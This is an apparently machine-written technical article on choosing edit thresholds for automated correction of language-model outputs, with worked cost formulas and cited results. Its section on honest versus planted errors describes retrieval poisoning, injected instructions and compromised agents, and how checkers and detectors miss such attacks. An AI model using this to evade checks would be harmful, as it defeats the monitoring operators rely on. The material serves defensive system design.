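# Setting edit thresholds for automated correction of AI outputs

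## Automated output correction and the errors it can make

Automated output correction uses software to check each output after a language model writes it and replace the output if it looks wrong. Developers use it mostly to correct invented facts and policy violations. It could also catch outputs that an attacker has altered, though few studies have tested this. The software can err by leaving a bad output unchanged or by replacing a good one, and a single number, the edit threshold, strongly affects which error is more common.

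### The parts of a correcting system

The *model* writes the output. A *checker* evaluates it and produces a score or verdict. An *editor*, which may be the same model as the checker, writes the replacement text. The *edit gate* is the rule that determines whether the replacement is used, usually by accepting it when the checker's score is at or above an *edit threshold*.

In a constructed example, a hospital runs an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The leaflet for one drug gives the adult dose as 10 mg once a day, but someone has tampered with a document that the model reads. When a patient asks how much to take, the model writes "Take 100 mg once a day. Take it with food." The checker compares each sentence with a trusted copy of the leaflet and scores the first sentence 0.94 for likely error and the second 0.05. The editor drafts "Take 10 mg once a day."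 The edit threshold is 0.80, so the gate allows the edit and the patient reads 10 mg. If the hospital had set the threshold at 0.95, the patient would have read 100 mg. A threshold that high is a *conservative threshold*, which keeps the original text unless the case for editing is strong.

Microsoft offers a form of automated correction in its Azure cloud. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on the company's blog, describes how it works. A checker marks the parts of an answer that lack support in a grounding document, the source the answer should follow. Each marked sentence triggers a new request to the generative model, which rewrites the sentence to agree with the document, or may drop it if the document contains nothing related.

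*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which the gate is easier to see. Its checker splits a long answer into single claims, searches for evidence on each and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Only if the share of supported claims falls below a set threshold does an editor rewrite the answer, with the doubtful claims and the evidence in its prompt. The system accepts a rewrite only if it raises that share. This is the hospital's rule with the scale reversed, because a high score here means a good output and the system acts on scores below the threshold. *RAIL Guard* (2026), a safety layer for AI agents, also acts on low scores.

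The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes correction during training, during generation and after generation. Training-time correction changes the model before deployment, typically using human feedback. Customers who rent a closed model often cannot do this. Generation-time correction steers an answer while the model is still writing it. This is quick, but the checker has to judge unfinished sentences. After "Take 100", for example, it cannot tell whether "mg" or "ml of water" will follow. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies this missing future text as the weakness of checkers that run token by token. Correction after generation works on the finished answer without changing the model.

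### Overwriting and the alternatives

A checker that finds a problem can do several things besides overwrite the output. *Error and Remediation*, part of the documentation for the Guardrails AI toolkit, lists these options for a failed check: log it and pass the output on, raise an exception for other software to handle, ask the model again with a note of which criteria failed, fix the output by program, remove the offending field, or return nothing. A designer can also attach a visible warning or send the case to a person. Human review takes time and money, but the reviewer can read both the original and the corrected version.

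Some systems combine correction with rejection. In *Carolina Guide* (2026), an assistant for questions about academic policy, the checker corrects minor violations automatically and rejects drafts with major ones. In *OSGuard* (2026), the checker supervises agents operating a computer. When it blocks a proposed action, it returns its reason, and the agent, not the checker, proposes another action from the same state.

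Overwriting is attractive because cutting the unsupported parts from an answer can leave the rest incoherent, as katelynrothney pointed out, and a user is better off with a repaired answer than a refusal. But unlike a block or a warning, an overwrite is usually invisible. Microsoft's system corrects the text before the user sees it, so a patient who reads a wrong dose can't know that the model first wrote the right one. The operator may not know either. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes monitoring that records only "remediated 5,000 issues" and doesn't distinguish the repaired faults from the legitimate content that the repairs corrupted.

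An edit is also new text, which can be wrong. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues asked people to inspect corrections to 30 answers, which contained an average of 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones. The system fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. That works out to about one and a half claims fixed and a little over one correct claim lost per answer, though a lost claim was not necessarily replaced by a false one. Thirty answers is a small sample, but these results make it hard to assume that editing does no harm.

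### The five outcomes

An output is good or bad before the gate acts, the gate keeps or overwrites it, and an overwritten bad output may or may not come out good. In the hospital case:

| Output before the gate | What the gate does | What happens to the dose | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keeps it | "10 mg once a day" stands | Good output kept |
| Good | Overwrites it | "10 mg once a day" becomes "10 mg twice a day" | False correction |
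| Bad | Keeps it | The tampered "100 mg once a day" stands | Missed attack |
| Bad | Overwrites it | "100 mg once a day" becomes "10 mg once a day" | Repair |
| Bad | Overwrites it | "100 mg once a day" becomes "50 mg once a day" | Failed repair |

A *false correction* is any overwrite of an output, or part of one, that was already right. Some are harmless, such as changing "10 mg once a day" to "10 mg every day". A *missed attack* is an output that an adversary altered and the gate left in place. If the model made the mistake itself, it is an ordinary missed error. These outcomes differ in how much harm they do, and those differences should determine the threshold.

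Accuracy before and after correction does not show how many outputs fell in each row. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models revise their own answers. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gained 25.5 percentage points on school arithmetic problems. Revision corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 right ones, or 19.1% of those the model had originally got right. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) works through a published case in which GPT-4 fell from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after revising its work. Those totals could mean that revision spoiled 8 right answers and corrected none of the nine wrong ones, that it spoiled 17 and corrected all nine, or anything in between.

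### Rates, and what moving the threshold does to them

Suppose the hospital's assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are bad. The *base rate*, the share of outputs that are bad before the gate acts, is 5%. At a threshold of 0.80, the gate edits 40 of the bad answers and 19 of the good ones.

- The *detection rate* is the share of bad outputs on which the gate acts: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The *false edit rate* is the share of good outputs on which the gate acts: 19 of 950, or 2%.
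- *Edit precision* is the share of the gate's edits that were made to bad outputs: 40 of 59, or 68%.

Raising the threshold to 0.95 removes some edits and adds none, so the detection rate and the false edit rate can only fall or stay the same. If the gate now edits 25 bad answers and 2 good ones, the detection rate drops to 50%, the false edit rate drops to 0.2%, and precision rises to 93%. Lowering the threshold again reverses all three changes.

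Precision usually rises with the threshold because mistaken edits tend to have lower scores, but this isn't guaranteed, since a checker can be badly and systematically wrong. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested claims about materials against a database. A simple version of their checker flagged 116 "errors" in band gaps, an electronic property of solids. In 107 of those cases, the model had given the correct experimental value, and the database held figures from a calculation method that underestimates band gaps. A gate that acted on those flags would have had an edit precision of at most 8%.

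All three rates describe when the gate acts, so two more are needed to describe how well the editor writes. The *repair rate* is the probability that an edit turns a bad output into a good one, and the *damage rate* is the probability that an edit turns a good output into a bad one. These rates may not track the detection rate. Across claim types in the chemistry study, edits repaired 80 to 97% of the wrong claims that the checker flagged, while the detection rate ranged from 19% to 94%. Better editing could have done little for the claim types with the lowest detection rates, because the checker missed most of their errors.

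The share of bad outputs that the system fixes is the detection rate times the repair rate, and the share of good outputs that it spoils is the false edit rate times the damage rate. Published results often give only these products. *BiVerify* (2026), a method for correcting mathematical answers, fixed 261 of 647 wrong answers (40%) and spoiled 22 of 543 right ones (4%). Readers can't tell from those totals alone how often it edited a right answer harmlessly.

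*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a further measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, the score ranks the good case higher more often than the bad one. AUROC is useful for comparing scores before choosing a threshold, but a designer still has to find out what a particular threshold will do.

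### Honest errors and planted ones

An honest error is unintended, such as when the model gets a dose wrong or reads the wrong row of a table. A planted error is one that an adversary chose, and it can reach the output by several routes. Many assistants fetch passages from a document collection and add them to the model's input, so an attacker who can add a poisoned document to the collection can steer the answer. An attacker can also inject an instruction, for example through a web page or a software tool's result, that diverts the model from the user's task. In systems where several models pass work to one another, one of these agents may be compromised. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for such systems, creates a compromised agent by adding malicious instructions to a single agent's system prompt (its standing instructions). *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) demonstrates that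 malicious agents can craft replies that lead the managing agent to a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing.

An incorrect instruction such as "Take 100 mg once a day" reads the same whether it came from an ordinary model error or an attack, but the evidence used to score it differs. A model is often less confident when it makes an ordinary error, and a threshold fitted on such errors relies on that lower confidence. An attacker can produce errors about which the model is very confident, and the threshold may miss them.

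In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how false comments on a web page affected four fast decision models, which return a choice and a confidence without written reasoning. The models chose which button to click, and the researchers used a confidence threshold to accept or reject each click, not to overwrite it. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 2.6 percentage points on clean pages and about 36 on pages with a false comment. When the comment asserted a false result, one model, Jev 1.13, fell from 95% correct to 37%, but its mean confidence fell only from 93% to 83%. Raising the threshold did not reliably remove the errors.

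Some comments in that study misdescribed the inputs rather than the result, claiming for instance that A "denotes −2" when the page gave it as 2. These comments misled the models most effectively on easy problems. The models did the arithmetic correctly but from a false premise, so their high confidence may have reflected only the sound arithmetic, which makes such errors hard to handle with a confidence threshold.

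A checker trained on errors from ordinary runs can also rely on signals that become unreliable under attack. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations during ordinary runs, then used it to score, but not edit, tool calls made under attack. For one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.695 on ordinary runs to 0.431 in a condition called system override, though it held up under the other two attacks. Token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty over each word of the call, scored 0.758 under system override.

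Detectors can also miss tampering when more of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that make a system decline to answer when the retrieved passages look suspicious. With thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate, a detector caught 59 of 60 attacker-chosen answers when the context held one poisoned passage, but none when it held five. The main experiments retrieved five passages at a time, so in the second case there were probably few or no clean passages to contrast with the poisoned ones.

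*Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), however, studied attacks that tamper with factual questions before they reach the model, and found higher uncertainty in the corrupted answers. Together with the entropy result, this suggests that some scores keep a usable signal under attack, at least until an adaptive attacker, one who changes the attack in response to the gate, targets the checker itself.

A checker that compares outputs with a source is vulnerable in a different way because it treats the source as true. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the output names a patient as Kevin, the grounding source says Jane, and the system changes the name to Jane. This fixes an error if the source is right. Suppose the hospital's checker has no trusted copy of the leaflet and uses the same poisoned document as the model. A tampered answer of 100 mg matches the document and passes. If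 the model ignores the poison and writes 10 mg, the checker finds a conflict, the editor drafts "100 mg", and the gate replaces the correct dose with the attacker's.

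## Working out the threshold from costs and base rates

The hospital's edit threshold of 0.80 was an assumption. A designer can instead calculate the threshold from the cost of each error and the quality of the editor, and it is often far below 0.80.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an output is bad, given its score. A checker's raw score is seldom a true probability, but suppose for now that the hospital's is. Let r be the repair rate, h the damage rate, M the cost of leaving a bad output in place, and F the cost of spoiling a good one. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of M to F affects the result.

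If the gate keeps the output, the expected cost is M times the chance that the output is bad. If the gate overwrites it, the edit can fail to repair a bad output or spoil a good one.

Cost of keeping = pM

Cost of editing = p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)hF

Subtracting one from the other shows that editing is cheaper when

prM > (1 − p)hF

The left side is what the edit saves on average and the right side is what it destroys. Solving for the value of p at which the two are equal gives the threshold:

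p* = hF / (hF + rM)

Suppose the editor repairs 80% of the bad answers it is given and spoils 50% of the good ones. Suppose also that leaving a bad answer in place costs 10F, where F is the cost of spoiling a good one. Then p* is 0.5 / (0.5 + 8), or about 0.06, so the gate should overwrite even an answer that has a 94% chance of being right. Among 100 such answers, 6 are bad and the editor repairs 4.8 of them, which saves 48F. The other 94 are good and the editor spoils 47 of them, which costs 47F, so editing comes out slightly ahead.

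The threshold is above one half only when hF is greater than rM. The rule "leave the original alone unless it is probably wrong" therefore rests on an assumption about costs. With the same editor, the hospital's threshold of 0.80 would be right only if spoiling a good answer cost 6.4 times as much as leaving a bad one, and a threshold of 0.95 would need a ratio of about 30.

M may not be ten times F. If the editor turns a correct dose into a wrong one, the patient reads a wrong dose, just as if the editor had missed an error, so it is natural to set F equal to M. This raises the threshold to 0.38. The argument for a higher M applies mainly to tampering, because an attacker picks the most harmful error, while an editor's mistakes fall more or less anywhere. Editing quality matters just as much as M and F. With M equal to F, cutting the damage rate from 50% to 5% lowers the threshold back to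 0.06, the same effect as multiplying M by ten.

The formula leaves out the computing time and delay that each edit adds. If these count as a loss of K per edit, the threshold becomes (hF + K) / (hF + rM). Zhang defines the value of a gate similarly, with one weight for spoiled answers and another for computation, but the experiments set the first weight to 1 and the second to 0. They therefore can't show which gate is best when spoiling an answer does more or less harm than repairing one prevents. The formula also treats a failed repair as if it did the same harm as the original error, so it undervalues an edit that fails but reduces the harm, as may happen when "100 mg" becomes "50 mg", and overvalues one that fails and makes the error more persuasive.

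The values of r and h should describe outputs near the threshold, since moving the threshold changes only how those outputs are treated. Suspicious outputs may also be hard to fix. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that, on a question set with objective answers, five models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, yet their accuracy barely changed. When an oracle guided the revision, two of the models fixed about 17% of their wrong answers, while guessing again at random would have fixed 33%. Lowering r from 0.8 to 0.17, with M still at 10F, raises the threshold from 0.06 to 0.23.

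### Editing everything

Some systems have no gate and simply ask for a revision of every answer. The probability p is then the base rate, or one minus the accuracy a. If the two errors cost the same, the rule becomes

r / h > a / (1 − a)

The right side rises steeply with accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* puts it at 3 for a model with 75% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) derives the same condition and gives 9 for 90% accuracy, so a model at that level that is twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one still loses accuracy overall. At 95%, even an editor that repairs every error lowers accuracy if its damage rate exceeds 1/19, about 5.3%.

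When the costs are unequal, the left side becomes rM / (hF). For the clumsy editor with M = 10F, this ratio is 16, so editing everything is worthwhile at 94% accuracy but not at 95%. The break-even error rate is therefore about 0.06, the same as the earlier threshold.

Several groups have measured the two rates across every answer a model reviewed, including those it left unchanged. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured "confidence", the probability that a right answer stays right (1 − h), and "critique", the probability that a wrong answer becomes right (r). They asked 11 models to reconsider their answers on tasks including GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage). In *Correction and Corruption*, one model instead solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solution. The table combines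 some of these results with two of Zhang's and compares the ratio each reviser achieved with the ratio it needed.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Damage rate | r / h | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K (Yang and colleagues) | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K (Yang and colleagues) | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 | −1.5 |
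| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K (Yang and colleagues) | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 75 | 22 | +0.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.5 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 shown Mistral's solution, arithmetic (*Correction and Corruption*) | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 1.5 | 5.2 | −16.4 |
| Mistral shown Llama 3.2's solution, arithmetic (*Correction and Corruption*) | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 13.9 | 0.5 | +50.6 |

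GPT-4 Turbo spoiled a smaller share of its right answers than Llama3-8B did and had the better ratio, but it lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to repair. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B repaired a larger share of its errors than Olmo did but still came out behind.

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, by Liu and Meng, derives the same condition by modelling repeated revision as a process that moves answers back and forth between right and wrong. Liu and Meng tested 7 models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, and found that a damage rate of about 0.5% separated the models that revision helped from those it hurt. Only o3-mini (up 3.4 percentage points), Claude Opus 4.6 (up 0.6) and o4-mini (no change) avoided a loss, and GPT-5 was among the models that got worse. The 0.5% limit is roughly what the condition gives for a model with 95% accuracy and a 10% repair rate. When GPT-4o-mini was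 told to verify its answer before revising, its damage rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A damage rate of 2% can't cause a 6.2-point loss in one round, so the loss presumably built up over several.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the rates stay constant, repeated correction moves accuracy towards r / (r + h), whatever the starting point. For GPT-4 Turbo's rates on GSM8K, this limit is 88%, so further rounds would lower its accuracy from 93.6% towards 88%. A model gains from revision only while its accuracy is below the limit, which is the break-even condition in another form. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of decline in practice, with models failing to recognise their correct answers and replacing them with wrong ones over successive rounds.

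Better correctors raise the limit. If spoiling a right answer counts as much as fixing a wrong one, *BiVerify* would do more good than harm until accuracy reached about 91%. *AMTFV* (2026), which checks mathematical answers with tools, fixed 18.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.8% of right ones, for a limit of about 87%. ProgCo, an older method that both papers used for comparison, fixed 9.4% and spoiled 3.7%, for a limit of about 72%. At 95% accuracy, all three would do more harm than good if these rates held on an easier set of problems, which they may not.

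Whether review is worthwhile can depend on how harmful a new error is compared with an uncorrected one. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether errors in a simulator undermined a recommendation and then reviewed their own judgments. Review corrected 31 of GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments and introduced 10 new errors, while for GPT-5.6 Terra it corrected 17 and introduced 15. If new and uncorrected errors are equally harmful, review benefits both models. If a new error is twice as harmful, review still benefits Sol but does more harm than good for Terra.

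Both r and h depend on the instruction as well as the model, so a single pair of values per model is not enough. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for faults in its answers, its average repair rate over three tasks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but its damage rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. At equal costs, this raises p* from 0.24 to 0.40, so the more aggressive editor needs a stricter threshold.

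Repair and damage rates also depend on context. *Correction and Corruption* had one model choose among four candidate answers to each of 200 problems. Shuffling the candidates without changing them raised the repair rate from about 26% to 35% and the damage rate from under 2% to over 8%. A study can also mismeasure r. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that if software fails to find an answer in the model's text, the study usually counts it as wrong, so a revision that only tidies the format looks like a repair. A designer has to measure both rates with the editor, prompt and mix of questions that the system will actually use.

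### What a low base rate does

Attacks are usually rare, so even a low false edit rate can produce more false corrections than correct ones. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which attackers have tampered with 50 and the other 9,950 are good. A strict gate with a detection rate of 60% and a false edit rate of 0.1% acts on 30 tampered outputs and about 10 good ones. A loose gate with a detection rate of 90% and a false edit rate of 2% acts on 45 tampered outputs and 199 good ones. The loose gate catches 15 more attacks but makes 189 more false corrections, or about 12.6 for each extra attack caught.

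Good outputs outnumber tampered ones by 199 to 1, so a 2% false edit rate, which would be small if the two were equally common, produces more false edits than correct ones. Edit precision drops from 75% with the strict gate to 18% with the loose one.

The comparison also depends on the editor's rates. With r at 0.8 and h at 0.5, the strict gate repairs 24 outputs and spoils 5, while the loose gate repairs 36 and spoils about 100. For each extra repair, the loose gate now spoils about 7.9 more outputs, so it is better only if M is more than 7.9 times F.

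| Gate | Tampered outputs repaired | Tampered outputs still bad | Good outputs spoiled | Total cost if M = F | Total cost if M = 5F | Total cost if M = 10F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50F | 250F | 500F |
| Strict | 24 | 26 | 5 | 31F | 135F | 265F |
| Loose | 36 | 14 | 100 | 114F | 170F | 240F |
| Edit everything | 40 | 10 | 4,975 | 4,985F | 5,025F | 5,075F |

When the costs M and F are equal, the loose gate is worse than no gate. When M = 10F, it is slightly better than the other three options.

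If both gates use the same score, the looser gate, with its threshold of 0.06, makes all the stricter gate's edits plus 204 more. Of those 204, 15 (7.4%) are to tampered outputs. This is just above the p* of 5.9% at M = 10F, so the extra edits are only just worth making. The looser gate's overall precision of 18% should not be compared with p*, because it includes the strong cases as well as the marginal ones.

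The base rate also determines how much evidence the checker needs. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds that an output is bad before it is scored are 1 to 199. The 0.06 threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 16, so the gate should edit only at scores that are at least 12 times as common among bad outputs as among good ones. At a base rate of 5%, the same threshold requires a factor of only 1.2.

Intrusion detection has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits performance more than the system's ability to recognise intrusions does. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, focuses on the probability that an alarm reflects a real intrusion, which corresponds to edit precision here. When intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate may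 have to be unattainably low for that probability to be substantial. A person can dismiss a false intrusion alarm, but an edit gate acts on its alarms automatically, so each false one may leave a wrong answer.

A benchmark can easily hide this. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) had ten agents check their own solutions to command-line tasks. On average, they detected 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones, and when a check signaled an error, it was right 93% of the time. But those figures are consistent only if about two thirds of the solutions were wrong. If only 0.5% were wrong, about 3% of the error signals would be right, assuming the same detection rate and a false alarm for each of the other 10% of correct solutions.

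### Capping false edits instead of pricing them

Many organisations can't put values on M and F, or can't agree on them. They can instead limit the share of good outputs the gate may overwrite, to 0.1% for example, and catch as many bad outputs as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. The designer lowers the threshold until the false edit rate reaches the limit. If harmless rewrites don't matter, the limit can apply to the false edit rate times the damage rate instead.

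A designer can cap the rate of edits to good outputs without knowing the base rate of attacks or how much harm each kind of error does. This is an advantage when attacks are too rare to count, or when attackers can change the number of attacks at will. The designer needs only a sample of good outputs large enough to estimate a very small rate.

A cap still implies a judgment about how M compares with F. If the designer of the 10,000-output system picks the strict gate because of a 0.1% cap, the choice makes sense on cost only if M is below 7.9F. It is worth calculating this limit and asking whether people would accept it. The limit also changes with the number of attacks. If the number of tampered outputs rises from 50 to 500, the loose gate makes 1.2 more false corrections for each extra attack it catches, instead of 12.6. Under the cost rule, the designer would loosen the gate, but the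 cap keeps it where it was. A rate cap also doesn't limit the total damage, since 0.1% of ten million good outputs a day is 10,000 overwrites.

A designer can instead set a minimum detection rate and choose the threshold that meets it with the fewest false edits. This suits a system where a single missed attack is intolerable, but a weak checker will overwrite many good outputs to reach the required rate.

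### Two thresholds with a person between them

A third option is to leave doubtful cases to someone else. Under C. K. Chow's rule, a classifier refuses to decide when the expected cost of deciding exceeds the cost of refusing. For an edit gate, this usually means two thresholds. The gate keeps the original below the lower threshold, applies the edit above the upper one, and sends everything in between to a person for review.

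Let a review cost R, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. Keeping the output costs pM, so review is better when p is above R / M. Editing costs p(1 − r)M + (1 − p)hF, so review is better when that is more than R. With the clumsy editor (r = 0.8, h = 0.5), M = F and R = 0.3F, the gate should keep outputs with p below 0.30, send those with p from 0.30 to 0.67 to a person, and edit the rest.

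Sometimes the most suspicious outputs, rather than those in the middle range, should go to a reviewer. With M at 10F and R equal to F, the same calculation favors keeping outputs below 0.06, editing those from 0.06 to 0.33, and sending those above 0.33 to a reviewer. This is because a failed repair leaves a bad output in place, which is now very expensive. When an output is almost certainly bad, the editor's 20% failure rate costs about 2F on average, twice the cost of a review. For outputs that are probably fine, an automatic edit costs less than a review.

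The usual arrangement, in which people review outputs in the middle range of suspicion, is right only when hF is greater than (1 − r)M, which makes the cost of editing fall as outputs become more suspicious. Designers who expect serious attacks should check this condition before they copy the arrangement.

Human review also has limited capacity. If reviewers can handle 50 cases a day and the band contains 200, R is no longer constant, because each extra case delays the others. Waiting can sometimes resolve doubt at a lower cost. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is costly, or ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. Waiting wouldn't help a patient who needs an answer now, but it could suit an agent partway through a long task.

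### When to hold back and when to step in early

The case for caution is that hF may be larger than rM, which happens when the original outputs are mostly good, the editor is unreliable, or a later step would catch the error anyway. For example, *Correction and Corruption* reports on 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model that wrote them broke 28 when asked to revise them, and 100 when it also saw material from a second model. A gate that let all those edits through would have gained nothing, since there was nothing to repair.

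Agents can also correct their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent that was looking up a flight and typed the departure city into the browser's address bar. It noticed one step later and soon returned to the airline's site. If an agent recovers with probability s, and recovery takes little effort, the expected loss from leaving the error in place is only (1 − s)M. When s is one half and M = 10F, the clumsy editor's threshold rises from 0.06 to 0.11.

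M often grows with time, which favors intervening early. A wrong number in the second step of a calculation spoils every later step that uses it, and an agent can't undo a payment by revising its reasoning afterward. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested correction during reasoning on 2,700 mathematics problems. A checker validated steps as the model wrote them and injected a correction when it found an error. Accuracy rose for all three models, by between 1.4 and 5.6 percentage points. The checker could judge only verifiable steps and couldn't catch errors in prose, so its corrections probably had a higher r and a lower h than a general-purpose editor's would.

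The chance that a model will correct itself is also a weaker reason to delay an edit when the error was planted. The flight-booking agent could tell from the page that something had gone wrong. A model that has read a leaflet with a planted false dose has nothing on the page to contradict it, so it is likely to repeat that dose however long it has to reconsider.

Zhang's experiments include one case of revising too much and one of revising too little. The gates decided from the first answer alone whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. Compared with revising everything, accuracy with the gate was about 14 points higher in the first case and about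 28 points lower in the second. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the records don't show that every gate was evaluated on data independent of the data used to build it.

One system may need both policies. Suppose the hospital's editor copies doses from a trusted leaflet, so that r is 0.95 and h is 0.02, and leaving a wrong dose in place is ten times as bad as spoiling a correct one. The threshold is then 0.002. If 5% of answers are bad, the editor will overwrite nearly every dose the model writes, so the hospital might as well look doses up instead of asking the model. For general advice about side effects, where the editor writes freely, r might be 0.5 and h 0.3, and leaving a mild inaccuracy might be half as bad as spoiling a good explanation, which gives a threshold of 0.55.

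## Choosing the score that decides whether to edit

The cost rule requires p, the probability that an output is bad, but a checker supplies only a number, which can be produced in several ways. If that number doesn't help distinguish good outputs from bad ones, no threshold will make the gate useful.

### How the scores work

The editor's own token probabilities are the score that needs the least extra computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. Software can multiply these probabilities, average them or take the lowest. Suppose the editor drafts a dose in three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The product is 0.32, the geometric mean is 0.69 and the minimum is 0.4. The mean partly hides the low-probability token, which in a dose is probably the number. All three summaries measure how likely the editor is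 to write the replacement, which can be high even when the replacement is wrong.

Some rented models don't expose token probabilities, but a designer can still ask the model to state its confidence, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on general knowledge questions in *Return or Revise?*. A model drafted an answer from memory, and a gate then decided whether to revise the draft using Wikipedia passages. When the gate relied on the model's stated probability that its draft was true, it sent 85 to 93% of drafts for revision, and accuracy was at most 0.09 percentage points higher than when every draft was revised.

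A separate verifier compares a claim with evidence and typically divides its probability among three verdicts: supported, contradicted and not addressed. An edit gate should normally use the probability of contradiction, not one minus the probability of support. Suppose the hospital's leaflet doesn't mention food, and the verifier gives "Take it with food" 0.10 for supported, 0.05 for contradicted and 0.85 for not addressed. One minus support is 0.90, so a gate using that score with a threshold of 0.80 would overwrite a sentence the leaflet doesn't contradict. Even a high probability of contradiction means little if the evidence is wrong, as with the database that underestimated band gaps.

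Agreement among repeated runs can serve as the score without access to the model's internals. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) had models correct each sentence eight times and kept each edit that appeared in at least a set number of the eight versions. On CWEB-G, a collection of web text with few errors, requiring all eight versions to agree raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B's edits from 19.8% in a single run to 37.9%. It also lowered the share of needed edits that the model made from 61.5% to 33.1%.

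Agreement shows that an edit is stable, but not that it's correct. Most of the edits that all eight versions agreed on didn't match the human corrections. The best threshold also depended on how much correction the text needed. It was eight out of eight on CWEB-G for all three general-purpose models, but only one to three out of eight on JFLEG, where sentences need the most changes.

Agreement among several different checkers works in a similar way, but it adds evidence only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

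With enough labelled edits, a designer can also train a classifier to predict which edits will help. Zhang trained small classifiers on features of the first answer, such as its confidence and whether software could parse it. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model that read the question, the draft and the retrieved passages. They graded both the draft and its revision for every training question, so the classifier learned to predict repair, harm or no change. Their score is the predicted probability of repair minus the predicted probability of harm.

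If these predictions are accurate, they replace p, r and h in the cost rule. Editing is worthwhile when

P(repair) × M > P(harm) × F

When M equals F, the gate should edit whenever the score is above zero. The score accounts for drafts that are probably wrong but that the editor can't fix. The repair-and-harm version raised accuracy by 0.23 to 0.68 points on average across three retrieval methods, compared with a classifier that predicted only whether the draft was right. Only the largest gain was statistically significant across training runs, so predicting whether the draft is right may be good enough in practice.

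### Why filtering revisions is as hard as judging the first answer

Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated runs all draw on information the model already has. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (July 2026) argues that scores of this kind are no better at separating harmful revisions from useful ones than at separating correct first answers from incorrect ones.

Hu had models answer multiple-choice questions, showed them a summary of how a panel of peers had answered, and asked the questions again. The panel always disagreed with the model. The summary gave the number of peers who chose an answer, sometimes with their average confidence, but no evidence or argument. The main tests used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which invites popular misconceptions. A revision counted as harmful if the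 model abandoned a right answer and as beneficial if it abandoned a wrong one.

The proof is short. Consider only the questions on which the model changed its answer. Each question has one right option, so a model that abandons a right answer must end up with a wrong one. A revision is therefore harmful exactly when the first answer was right. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the cases with one label against the cases with the other, and here "harmful revision" and "right first answer" label exactly the same cases. For any score s, then, on the revised questions,

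AUROC of s for harmful revisions = AUROC of s for right first answers

This also holds for the best possible score built from a given set of signals. If those signals carry little information about whether the first answer was right, no combination of them can identify the harmful revisions.

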